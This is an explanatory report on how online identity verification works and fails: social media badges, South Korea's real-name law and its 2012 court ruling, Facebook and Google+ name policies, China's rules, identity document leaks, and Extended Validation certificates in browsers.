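# Platform verification, 2007 to 2026: what it teaches about proving human or official identity online

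## What a verification badge claims and how it can fail

A verification badge is a mark, usually a checkmark, that an online platform puts beside an account name to show that it has checked something about the account. Twitter introduced the best-known one in 2009 as a defence against impersonation, which means running an account that poses as another real person or organisation. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube later launched their own, mostly with similar icons and wording. The issuer is the body that does the check and grants the badge. This is usually the platform, though a few platforms also let outside organisations issue badges.

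Issuers differ widely in what they check, so users can learn little from the word "verified" alone. The British *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the largest platforms to offer every adult user a way to verify their identity, but the process "may be of any kind" and need not involve documents. A checkmark may therefore be based on a passport, a selfie, a follower count or a credit card.

### Six claims that share one mark

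The oldest claim is that the account belongs to the person it names. To support it, an issuer needs identity proofing, which means checking evidence, such as a passport or a company record, that an applicant is who they say they are. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, divides this work into two main parts. Validation means confirming that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and verification means confirming that the applicant holds the identity in it. A forged passport should fail validation, while a thief using someone else's real passport passes validation but should fail verification. Platforms use "verification" far more loosely, for schemes with both steps, one of them or neither.

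Even a sound identity check can leave readers mistaken about who runs an account, because names are not unique. In *The Failure of Account Verification* (2022), the blogger giovanh pointed out that a platform can confirm an account is "the real one" only if it knows whom readers will take the account to be, which depends on the reader as well as the account. For example, a plumber who shares a senator's name can honestly pass a passport check and still mislead people.

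Verifying that an account speaks for an institution takes different evidence from verifying a person's identity. An employee's passport shows who she is, but not whether her employer has authorised her to speak. The issuer needs a record that the institution exists and evidence that it controls the account. Control of a domain name, an internet address such as example.org, can supply that evidence. The social network Bluesky (2025) has let people use their own domains as usernames since 2023, so a reader who already knows an agency's web address can recognise its account.

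Facebook Verified, a free badge that Meta launched in July 2026, claims much less, only that some real person is behind the profile. The user records a short video selfie, and Facebook compares it with the photos already on the profile. Meta states in *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) that the badge is neither an endorsement of the user nor a guarantee of trustworthiness.

However, one person can run many accounts. Polls and product reviews need each person to have only one. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, an analysis for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, found no stated limit on how many accounts a single face may verify. To enforce such a limit, an issuer must be able to recognise people it has already checked, which intrudes on their privacy more than checking a selfie once. Personhood credentials, which would let holders show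 they are people without revealing who they are, have been proposed partly to ease this trade-off.

Prominence and payment are the remaining claims, and neither identifies anyone. Twitter's free badge, now known as legacy verification, went only to accounts that were authentic, active and "notable", meaning prominent. YouTube required 100,000 subscribers in 2023. A novelist can meet a threshold like that under a pseudonym. X, as Twitter has been called since 2023, says its blue checkmark means that an account has an active X Premium subscription and meets some eligibility rules. X also says the checkmark "does not mean that the account has been ID verified".

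Four badges, all of them blue checkmarks or close relatives, show how far the claims come apart.

| Badge | What the issuer requires | What a reader can reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's legacy badge, 2009 to 2023 | Confirmed identity, prominence, recent activity | The account belongs to the well-known person or body it names |
| X's blue checkmark | Paid subscription, confirmed phone number, no recent change of name or photo, no signs of deception | Somebody pays for the account |
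| Meta's paid badge | Paid subscription and an identity check, which Meta attempts from activity on its apps | Somebody pays, and Meta is satisfied about who it is |
| Facebook Verified | Video selfie that matches the profile photos, age 18 or over, good standing | Somebody who looks like the photos recorded a video |

### From application to revocation

Suppose a county hospital wants a badge for the account where it announces closures and vaccine clinics. Several steps lie between the hospital wanting a badge and a patient deciding to believe a post, and each step can fail in its own way.

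A hospital that wants a badge has to apply, if the issuer takes applications. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the schemes open in January 2023 and found that Snapchat offered no standard way to request its "Snap Star" status. Where applications are open, eligibility rules turn away genuine applicants before anyone looks at their evidence. Under Twitter's *About Verified Accounts*, the policy in force in 2022, an applicant could not have been locked out for breaking the site's rules in the previous year, although Twitter allowed exceptions for accounts at high risk of impersonation. A politician whose identity was undisputed could fail that test. Facebook Verified is not available for Pages, the accounts that organisations use, so the hospital could not have it. The typical failure at this stage is that the issuer refuses a genuine applicant,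 and the public sees only an account without a badge.

The evidence behind a badge can be forged or stolen. NIST also lists the injection attack, in which an attacker feeds false material, such as a forged video of a user, into the checking software. Evidence can also be circular. Babbs and Stewardson observe that Facebook Verified appears to compare two likenesses that both come from the user, with no independent source such as an identity document. If someone built a profile around an invented face and could animate it convincingly, the check would be comparing the fake with itself. Meta has not explained how it would prevent this.

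Then a reviewer or a program weighs the evidence and decides. A lenient threshold lets impostors through (a false grant), while a stricter one rejects more genuine applicants whose documents are old, foreign or in a former name. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both.

A verification check establishes something about an applicant on a particular day, but the platform attaches the result to an account, and accounts change. Even a perfect check does not protect against account takeover, in which a stranger gains control of a genuine account and its badge. In October 2026, according to Fox News' *Why verified social media accounts can still lead you into a scam* (2026), hijackers used Microsoft's own X account to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to its more than 13 million followers. Xiao and colleagues place takeover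 outside verification's threat model, the set of dangers it exists to counter, and compare it to a break-in at a website with a valid security certificate. That is a fair account of what issuers promise, but it doesn't help a follower who trusted the post because of the badge.

Renaming an account exploits the same weakness without a break-in. Xiao and colleagues recount how a Washington Post journalist changed the username of an existing Twitter account to @SenatorEdMarkey, bought a temporary phone number and obtained a blue check. The account met the rules because it was old enough and had a phone number; the rules did not require proof that it belonged to the senator. X now suspends the checkmark whenever a holder changes name, photo or handle, until staff have reviewed the account again. Meta may remove its paid badge if the profile name no longer matches what the subscriber uploaded.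 Neither rule helps against a hijacker who leaves the name and photo unchanged.

A verification badge can also fail in how the platform displays it. In January 2023 Twitter showed the same blue check for paying subscribers and for people it had vetted under the old policy, and a reader could tell them apart only by opening the profile and clicking the mark. Facebook launched its new badge in Marketplace, Dating, Groups and on profiles, with feed posts to follow, so readers could not at first tell from a name in the feed whether the person had one. On X the subscription that includes the checkmark also gives priority in replies. Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that the real danger is how X's algorithm treats the mark.

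Readers usually interpret a badge quickly. *What sets Verified Users apart?* (2019), a study of Twitter's verified accounts, cites an average of three seconds of attention per tweet, which leaves people to judge by shortcuts. It attributes users' confusion of authenticity with credibility to the badge's rarity and visual prominence, even though Twitter repeatedly said the badge was not an endorsement. Readers can also mistake a missing badge for a sign of fraud. Twitter warned against this in 2009, when it wrote that the lack of a seal did not make an account fake.

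Someone has to keep checking a badge after it is granted, because hospitals merge, officials leave office and companies change hands. A badge that was accurate in March can be wrong by June even if nobody was dishonest. Meta tells Facebook users that they verify once and the badge travels with them, but Babbs and Stewardson found no mention of periodic checks or of new checks when a user's characteristics change.

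Revocation, the withdrawal of a badge after it is granted, is the last step in verification and often happens too late to matter. Twitter took about eight hours to remove a fake account with a blue check that impersonated the drug company Eli Lilly and announced free insulin. By then the post had spread widely, and patients and healthcare providers had responded with hope and confusion. Revocation can also confuse readers when it works as designed. X reserves the right to remove a checkmark at any time without notice, and a lapsed subscription, a new profile photo or a breach of the rules can each cause its removal. A reader who sees that a checkmark is gone therefore cannot tell whether the account's owner stopped paying or was caught committing fraud.

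Regulators have begun to write standards for parts of this sequence. In *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), a consultation on duties under the Online Safety Act, the British communications regulator Ofcom proposed four principles for identity verification schemes. Relevance means that the attributes an issuer checks should suit the scheme's purpose, reliability that there should be confidence users have those attributes, inclusivity that the scheme should not unduly exclude adults, and clarity that users should understand what verification means. The list has no separate principle for takeover or revocation. Babbs and Stewardson object that Ofcom would largely measure a scheme against the platform's own stated purpose, so a platform with a vague purpose could easily meet the standard.

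### What the errors do to a reader's odds

To see how these failures combine, suppose that 200 accounts claim to be known institutions, 100 of them genuine and 100 fake. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these accounts should put the chance that it is genuine at 50%. After checking for a badge, the reader should instead use the share of genuine accounts among the badged ones or among the unbadged ones, whichever applies.

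| Invented scheme | Genuine accounts with badge | Fake accounts with badge | Chance a badged account is genuine | Chance an unbadged account is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95 | 2 | 95 of 97, or 98% | 5 of 103, or 5% |
| Careless | 40 | 30 | 40 of 70, or 57% | 60 of 130, or 46% |
| Strict but narrow | 20 | 0 | 20 of 20, or 100% | 80 of 180, or 44% |

Under the careful scheme, both the badge and its absence are informative. A reader who believes every badged account and disbelieves every other one judges 193 of the 200 correctly. Under the careless scheme, the same reader judges 110 correctly, compared with about 100 for tossing a coin. The badge raises the chance that an account is genuine only from 50% to 57%, and its absence lowers it only to 46%. A reader who still treats the badge as near-proof is worse off than one who ignores it, because 30 impostors have it.

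The narrow scheme never gives a badge to an impostor. It resembles a badge that requires a high level of prominence, or one that few institutions request. The reader's habit still gets only 120 accounts right, because 80 genuine institutions look exactly like the fakes. An issuer that reports only how rarely impostors obtain its badge leaves out how often genuine institutions lack it.

The chance that a badged account is genuine also depends on how many impostors there are. If the careful scheme performs as well as before, giving badges to 95% of genuine accounts and 2% of fakes, but there are 900 fakes instead of 100, then 18 fakes get the badge. The chance that a badged account is genuine falls from 98% to 84% (95 of 113). So a failure rate measured in a platform's quiet years is a poor guide to how reliable its badge is during a wave of impersonation.

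Where badges are missing or unreliable, readers have also relied on informal cues, such as fluent writing, a plausible set of photographs or a familiar voice. Those cues worked because they took work to fake, but AI tools that generate text, faces and voices have removed most of that work.

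## Compulsory real names, from South Korea's law of 2007

From July 2007, South Koreans had to prove who they were before posting on the country's largest websites. The check was meant to let the police or a court find the author of an unlawful post, and legislators expected people who knew this to write with more care. It put no mark beside a user's name. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023), an English translation of the 2012 ruling that ended the scheme, traces the law to several incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters had exposed and abused private individuals.

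### How the check worked

At first the law covered portals and video or photo-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2007, 35 websites met these thresholds. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number covered rose from 37 to 153. Public bodies had the same duty whatever their traffic, and *제한적 본인확인제 본격 시행* (2007), a notice published when the law took effect, counted 1,150 of them.

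A site could check people by digital certificate, by fax or in person, but few did. Most paid a credit rating agency to do it. The user typed in a name and a resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen, and the agency confirmed that they matched. Some checks used a mobile phone or credit card number. The user then posted under a nickname, which was all other readers saw. The site had to keep the identity record for as long as the post stayed online and for six months after that, so if someone never deleted a comment, the site might keep their record indefinitely. A site that ignored an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won.

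In NIST's terms, matching a name to a registration number validates the evidence without verifying that the person typing is the person named. Anyone who knew somebody else's name and number could pass. Cho and Kim note in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, a 2012 conference paper, that most large Korean websites checked registration numbers at sign-up before the law required it, and that their existing members had nothing further to do.

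The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks, which it regarded as private. Foreign services could mostly ignore the rule. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택*, a 2011 study by Han and Kim of how people got round the law, recounts that Google refused in 2009 to apply the check to YouTube and instead disabled uploads and comments for users who had set their country to Korea. The study also describes how the Korean technology news site Bloter.net avoided the check. It closed its comment board in April 2010, when the regulator put it on the list of sites covered by the law, and reopened comments three months later through social network accounts. By March 2011 about 110 organisations had copied it, and the regulator decided not to apply the law to them for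 the time being.

### Whether people behaved better

The first reports were discouraging. *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* (Kim, 2007) described posts on the two leading portals, Naver and Daum, that called for the execution of 23 Koreans whom the Taliban had kidnapped. Both portals had started checking names that month. A handful of posts can't show whether abuse was rising or falling, though, and a report commissioned by the information ministry and published in October 2007 was more favourable. It found that malicious comments, especially those with severe swearing, made up a smaller share of the total than before, and that people were not posting less. But the ministry was assessing its own policy a few months after launching it.

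A 2010 study by the Korean researchers Woo, Nah and Choi, as summarised by Han and Kim, found that abuse fell in replies but not in main posts, and that fewer people took part in discussions. However, Cho and Kim point out that the study compared only the ten days before the law with the ten days after it.

The most widely circulated figure came from the Korea Communications Commission. Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, reported that a commission study had found only a 0.9% fall in malicious comments. That could mean 0.9 percentage points or 0.9% of the original number, but the fall was small either way.

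Cho and Kim had much more data. They collected about two million posts from between 2005 and 2010 on a large portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and the posts on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words, and compared the 60 days on either side of the law's start with the same period in 2006, when nothing had changed.

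| Forum | Year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Posts with swear words, next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, nicknames shown | 2007 (law begins between the periods) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, nicknames shown | 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper, real names shown | 2007 (law begins between the periods) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper, real names shown | 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

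On the portal, swearing rose by 0.7 percentage points the year before the law and fell by about 1.5 points in the year of the law. If 2007 would otherwise have gone like 2006, the law removed about two swearing posts in every hundred. That is a substantial cut from a rate of about 5%, though most of the swearing remained. Swearing on the newspaper forum barely changed. Its rate before the law was also only half a point below the portal's, which gives little support for displaying real names.

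The fall in swearing came mainly from the most prolific users, those with 16 or more posts a month, who wrote about three-quarters of everything on the portal forum. Their swearing rate halved, from 2.11% to 1.03%. People who posted once a month swore far more, and their rate fell only from 19% to 16%.

It is less clear that individual users swore less. Cho and Kim followed the 199 people who had sworn on the portal in the month before the law, and 32% of them swore again in the month after, compared with an equivalent figure of 30% in 2006. This gives no sign that the law reduced swearing among known offenders, though the measure counts anyone who swore even once, so it would miss heavy posters who cut down without stopping. Some of the improvement may have come from a change in who was posting. Two forums are also a small sample, and the paper's longer comparisons are harder to interpret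 because South Korea elected a president in December 2007.

A later study, Cho and Kwon's *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015), suggests the opposite. It examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites from the general election of April 2012, when the regulator had already announced that the law would be abolished. Five sites still checked names and 21 had stopped. On the sites that still checked, 18.1% of comments contained insults or swearing, against 11.5% on the others. Cho and Kwon conclude that the regulation may even increase abuse. That seems too strong, because sites weren't assigned at random and the ones that kept checking had far more heavy commenters, with 71 people writing 48% of the comments. Matching commenters by how much they wrote reduces this problem, but it cannot correct for differences between newspapers and their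 readers.

In the same data, people who commented through a social network account, which let others click through to their profile, were abusive in 10.7% of their comments, compared with 17.0% for other commenters. People chose how to log in, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. Still, it fits the idea that people care more about what acquaintances see than about what a website could tell the police.

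### The breach of 2011 and the court's ruling

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications, in a country of about 50 million people. Index on Censorship's *South Korea*, an August 2011 news item, lists names, mobile numbers and email addresses among the stolen data, and reports that the government would go ahead with plans to scrap the real-name system. Cooper's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* reports that the stolen data also included passwords and resident registration numbers, some of them encrypted. Cooper, a privacy lawyer, is partly right to argue that the real-name law made the breach worse. Large sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, but the law gave them a reason to keep doing so and required them to store the results. At the time, South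 Koreans could not replace a leaked registration number as they could a password.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down on 23 August 2012. Three people who could not comment anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites had brought the case, along with Media Today, an online news company. The judges accepted that the law's aim was legitimate and that identifying users was a relevant means of pursuing it, but they objected that the law restricted all users in order to reach a few wrongdoers.

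The judges' main reason was that the state had less restrictive options. Police could trace an author through an internet address, sites could remove or block a post, and victims could sue. The judges conceded that tracing fails when the culprit uses another person's computer or account, but noted that a name check also fails when the culprit uses another person's name and number. They also found the rule too broad. It applied to sites based on their estimated daily users, though nobody had a reliable way to count them, and the duty to keep records increased the risk of leaks.

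The court found little benefit to weigh against these harms. The Korea Communications Commission's own research contained no evidence that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly. Users had moved to foreign sites and exempt social networks, which left Korean companies with a burden their competitors did not have. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post. The judges also thought that people unsure what the law prohibited would stay silent rather than attach their name and number to an opinion.

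It is unclear how many people stopped posting. Cho and Kim found no lasting fall in participation on the two forums they studied, but Woo and colleagues did find a fall. Han and Kim surveyed 683 people who read or wrote about politics online and found that the most active participants were more likely to oppose the law. Those who opposed it were more likely to intend to censor themselves or move elsewhere. Few actually moved, since leaving a Korean portal meant giving up familiar tools and a reputation built over years.

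### After the ruling

No general duty to verify users replaced the one the court removed. Most websites lost the right to collect registration numbers, but according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013*, mobile phone companies still had to ask for them. A phone number could therefore be used in place of an identity document. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported in 2019 that the main portals still verified their users voluntarily.

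Two narrower duties survived the ruling. News sites had to check the names of people who commented on parties and candidates during election campaigns. The court upheld that rule in 2015 but struck it down in 2021. Public bodies must still verify people who post on their boards. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the court upheld this duty by five votes to four in December 2022.

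Polls continued to show majority support for real names online. In October 2019, after commentators linked a celebrity's death to malicious comments, 69.5% of respondents to a Realmeter poll favoured real names for online comments and 24% opposed them. A year later, a Hankook Research poll of 1,000 adults found 80% in support and 9% opposed, according to Shin (2021), *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system*. In 2021 a parliamentary subcommittee passed a bill to make commenters' account IDs public. According to Asia Economy's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?*, civil society groups objected that sites would have to collect identity information to issue the IDs, which would in effect revive the unconstitutional system.

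### Facebook and Google+

Facebook's policy was nearly the reverse of the Korean one. It required people to display the name they went by in everyday life, but usually checked only after someone complained. *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a comparison of Facebook with South Korea and China, quotes Richard Allan, then Facebook's policy director for Europe, arguing that "the creation of fake accounts threatens the integrity of our whole system."

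Checking names in response to complaints let people use reports against other users. In September 2014 Facebook locked out several hundred drag performers and other users, many of them in San Francisco, after one person reported their accounts as fake. Chris Cox, its chief product officer, apologised that October and said the policy had never required a legal name. In early 2015 Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota woman, lost access because Facebook doubted her surname, which was genuine. That December the company began testing changes in the United States. People who reported a name had to give more detail, and people whose names were challenged could explain special circumstances, such as having fled an abuser.

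Google launched its social network Google+ in June 2011 and began suspending accounts under a similar rule within weeks. It started accepting nicknames and some established pseudonyms in January 2012. In July 2014 it dropped all its restrictions on names and apologized for the difficulty they had caused. Both companies had treated an unusual name as evidence of a false one, so an impostor who picked an ordinary name was much less likely to be suspended.

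### China

China continued with real-name rules after South Korea stopped. On 28 December 2012, four months after the Korean ruling, it approved rules requiring internet companies to register users' real names. Global Voices, a network of bloggers and journalists, cited the Korean experience as a warning. More real-name rules took effect on 1 June 2017. Users could generally keep a public nickname while the platform held their identity, often through a phone number registered in their name.

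Li and Hui's *The Impact of Anonymity* examined how the 2017 rules affected the sharing of pirated material, which is easier to define than rudeness. Across more than 1.9 million posts on three large Chinese forums, piracy fell very briefly after the change but increased in the long run. A study of only the first few weeks would have found that the policy worked, which is a reason for caution about the early Korean results too.

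In July 2025 China opened a national online identity service, run by the police and the internet regulator. A person registers once with an identity document and a face scan, and receives a number and a digital certificate to present to platforms. These show that the state has confirmed the person's identity, so in most cases the platform does not need the name or document number. Use is officially voluntary. The design avoids one problem South Korea had, because a forum cannot leak registration numbers it never receives. It also concentrates the records in one place, and could let the authorities follow or cut off a person's accounts from a single point.

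### Stored documents

Platforms that collect identity documents themselves have continued to have them stolen. Tea, an app where women warn each other about men they have dated, disclosed in July 2025 that intruders had obtained about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts. The affected users had joined before February 2024, so the company was still storing their pictures long after it had decided whether to verify them.

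In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an attacker had compromised a customer service contractor, and that photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents might have been exposed. The users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Both leaks were much smaller than the Korean one, but a photographed passport with a matching selfie is more useful to a fraudster than a name and a number, because it can pass some of the checks that replaced number matching.

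### What identification can and cannot do

*인터넷 실명제* (Son and Jeong, 2019) contains two opposing essays on compulsory real names. Jeong Wan, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, supports them. He argues that requiring a name punishes nobody, because people can still write what they like. He expects people who must give their names to hold back their worst comments, which he considers kinder than letting them write freely and prosecuting them afterwards. Son Ji-won, a lawyer for the digital rights group Open Net, replies that only about one in ten people comment on news and fewer still are abusive, so the state would be treating the whole population as suspects to catch a small minority. Son adds that the main portals already verify their members and still have abusive comments.

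Jeong's argument is strongest when the person posting is careless or angry and uses their own account. An identity record then gives a victim somebody to sue, and it may still exist when an internet address leads only to a shared computer. Cho and Kim's figures suggest that this prospect restrains some people. It does much less to restrain someone who plans ahead, because they can sign up with a stolen identity, and the record then leads the police to the victim of the theft. Within two months of the law taking effect, the ministry reported that people were signing up to portals this way. More than nine million Naver members checked which usernames were registered to them, and some deleted a total of 104,000, "possibly due to identity theft or other reasons", an official told The Korea Times (*Identity Theft Hits Portal Sites*, 2007).

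Borrowed numbers are even harder to detect, since a friend or relative who lends a number will also answer the phone and confirm the check. The law also left people free to choose their nicknames, so a verified user could pose as somebody else. Readers had no way to tell when they saw the post, though the law might help to find the impostor later.

*Identifying the Problem* (2009), an article in the Journal of Korean Law, judged the system relatively ineffective against libel and proposed letting portals opt in instead. It also recommended more emphasis on civil remedies, which would target people who write harmful posts without requiring everyone else to identify themselves first.

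## Verified company names in browsers and email, 2007 to 2023

In 2007, web browsers began to display verified names for the companies that ran websites. Certificate companies checked the names and charged website owners for it, while browser makers decided how to display them. This lasted about twelve years, and near the end Google tested on millions of people whether the names made any difference.

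### What a website certificate proves

When a browser opens a page over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, the site sends it a certificate. This is a small file signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browsers accept. For most certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, for instance by emailing an address there. Such a certificate lets the browser confirm that it has reached paypal.com and that nobody in between can read or alter what the user types, but it doesn't establish who owns paypal.com. A fraudster who registers paypa1.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the final letter, can get the same kind of certificate.

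Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which went on general sale in 2007, include a company's legal name. According to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019), a certificate authority issues one only after verifying that the applicant is a genuine legal entity with a physical and business presence. At first, individuals, sole proprietors and general partnerships could not get one. Applicants pay more than for an ordinary certificate and wait days or weeks.

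The rules for extended validation (EV) certificates come from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers. Their main stated aim, quoted in Rowley and Hollebeek's *EV Certificates & DigiCert* (2018), is to tell users which legal entity controls a site. The rules also aim to help police investigations and to make phishing (using fake websites or messages to collect passwords and card details) harder, but they do not require the company to be honest.

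Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for a site with an EV certificate and showed details of the owner. Other browsers later put the company's legal name and country code beside the address. An impostor was not supposed to be able to get a certificate in the victim's name, so the protection depended on customers noticing that the name was missing from a fake site and leaving.

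### Whether anyone noticed

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, tested the green bar in September 2006, before the certificates were widely available. Twenty-seven people from the Seattle area used Internet Explorer 7 to explore the real websites of PayPal and Bank of the West, then opened 12 links and judged whether each led to a real or fake site. One group had read part of the browser's help file, which explained the green bar and the browser's phishing warnings. Another group saw the green bar without any explanation, and a control group never saw it.

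Some of the fakes had look-alike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others used a "picture-in-picture" attack, in which a web page draws a convincing browser window inside itself, with a false address bar. Participants accepted look-alike addresses as genuine 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning, and the false windows 63% of the time. The green bar did not help them spot either kind of fake. People who saw it without explanation performed much like the control group, and none of them reported using its colour to decide.

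Reading the help file partly backfired. People who had read it were more likely to correctly accept a genuine but odd-looking PayPal page, but they were also more likely than the control group to accept the false windows. Several of them expected the browser to warn them about every fake, so they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the site was safe. Warnings worked much better. Look-alike addresses that the browser marked as suspicious fooled people only 11% of the time, and nobody trusted a site that it blocked.

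A study of 27 people can detect only large effects, and the green bar was new to them. But they knew they were looking for fakes, so they were probably more watchful than they would have been at home.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that Google researchers ran in the Chrome browser, mostly over two weeks in January 2019. They hid the company name from a random 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who saw it as usual. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people relied on the name, those who could not see it should have left sooner or entered less information.

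| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the tab, as a share of page visits | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Submitted a form, per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download, per 100 page visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Opened the panel of site information, as a share of page visits | 0.25% | 0.02% |

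Only the last difference was statistically significant. The panel opened when a user clicked the name or the padlock, and people who saw the name opened it about twelve times as often. They rarely did anything once it was open, so some of those clicks may have been accidents.

The results for individual sites were less clear. Among the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates, five drew significantly fewer visits from people who couldn't see the name, at the 5% significance level, when chance alone should produce about one. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only one of the five remained significant, with 14.3 visits per user among people who couldn't see the name and 18.6 among those who could. The researchers could not adjust these figures for how much each group browsed overall, which might explain the gap. The experiment also included only genuine sites, so it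 measured whether a missing name made people suspicious but could not show how many of them a fake site would have fooled.

In a companion survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a picture of a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions had the correct country code beside the company name, one had no code, and others had the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The versions did not differ significantly in how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of the people shown any one version found the code strange. One wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

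Web addresses were little better at helping people identify sites. The researchers showed 1,180 Americans a copy of Google's login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google. They recommended that browsers warn people about suspicious sites instead of relying on users to notice a reassuring mark.

### A second Stripe, Inc

In 2017 Ian Carroll, then a high school student, registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. The payments company of that name is incorporated in Delaware. *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that each US state runs its own company register, so incorporating in Delaware gives a firm no exclusive right to its name in Kentucky. Carroll then bought an EV certificate for his company from Comodo. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes him as saying that he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate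 and less than an hour of his time, with about 48 hours between incorporating the company and getting the certificate.

In most browsers Carroll's company name would have appeared next to his site's address, so an attentive user could have checked the address. Apple's Safari hid the address and displayed only the company name. Carroll pointed out, in a passage that Willison (2017) quotes, that an attacker would therefore not need a convincing domain.

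Everything in the certificate was true, but Carroll's company was not the Stripe most people would have in mind. A certificate also records where a company is registered and its registration number, but browsers displayed only the name and country, and both companies were American. Showing the state would have helped only customers who knew where the real Stripe was incorporated.

True legal names can mislead in other ways. The certificate for the personal finance site mint.com named its owner, Intuit Inc., which many users may not have recognised. Another researcher got a certificate for a company he had named "Identity Verified", so that a browser would display those words as if they were the result of a check.

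Certificate authorities disagreed about what to do with Carroll's company. Comodo revoked its certificate in March 2018, at least four months after issuing it. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018), the issuer's own account, says an employee applied a rule against impersonation because Carroll had said he chose the name for its potential to confuse. Senior managers then decided that he had not tried to deceive anyone, apologised and offered him a new certificate. That April, Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that another authority had certified Carroll's Kentucky company. Ryan Sleevi, a Chrome engineer, replied that the certificate fully complied with the EV rules.

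DigiCert, a rival authority, had refused to issue certificates for look-alikes of Stripe and of the internet company Cloudflare, even though both applicants met the rules. DigiCert checks each request against the names it has already certified and asks the existing customer to approve a duplicate. Rowley and Hollebeek, who worked there, admitted that under this policy the first company to order a certificate can block others from getting one there for the same name, and that an impostor can go to another authority. They conceded that users could not tell the two Stripes apart.

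Some of the records used in the checks were also weak. Carroll (2018) complained that Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial database that certificate authorities used to confirm company details, was unreliable. Hollebeek agreed that the rules on such sources were "far too weak".

### Why browsers moved the name

Apple dropped the company name from Safari in 2018. *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced on 8 August that Chrome would move the name from the address bar to the panel behind the padlock. Four days later, *Intent to Ship* (Hofmann, 2019) announced a similar change to Firefox. The planned release dates were 10 September for Chrome and 22 October for Firefox (Computerworld, *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*).

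Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, based its decision mainly on evidence that the name did not make people behave more safely, but also on the space it took up and its potential to confuse. Its developers acknowledged that no single study proved the display useless or beyond improvement. Hofmann also cited the second Stripe, Inc, and noted that nobody had made changes to fix the problem in the 18 months since that demonstration.

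The certificate sellers objected. Entrust (2019) stressed, correctly, that only the display was changing and that the certificates remained technically the same. But the display was much of what buyers had been paying for. In 2018, Comodo sent a marketing email titled "How To Get The Green Address Bar On Your Website" (Hunt, *Extended validation certificates are dead*).

In *Intent to Ship*, Thayer (2019) forwarded the Firefox notice to a Mozilla mailing list, where people argued about it for days. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign, another certificate seller, wrote that he knew of no real attack that used a company name matching another company's, and that customers would not pay for certificates with no value. Tim Callan, who had helped write the EV specification, cited a survey of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites from February 2019, none of which had an EV certificate. In another study he cited,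 0.4% of the certificates on phishing sites were EV certificates, compared with 7% on harmless sites.

These figures support the sellers in that an EV certificate is evidence that a site is harmless. If a user thinks a site is equally likely to be harmless or fake, an EV certificate raises the chance that it is harmless to about 95%, based on the second study's numbers. But the lack of one lowers that chance only to 48%, because 93% of harmless sites had no EV certificate either. Since fake sites usually lack one, their victims would have learned almost nothing from the address bar. One participant also doubted that as many as 7% of harmless sites had EV certificates and suspected a biased sample.

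Eric Rescorla, another participant, raised a more basic objection. If phishers succeed with free or cheap certificates, they have no reason to buy expensive ones, so their absence from EV statistics does not show that EV stops them. If users did rely on the name, phishers might find EV certificates worth buying. The sellers replied that a phisher who registered a company would leave a trail for the police. Nick Lamb answered that Britain's company register did little to check the information people submitted.

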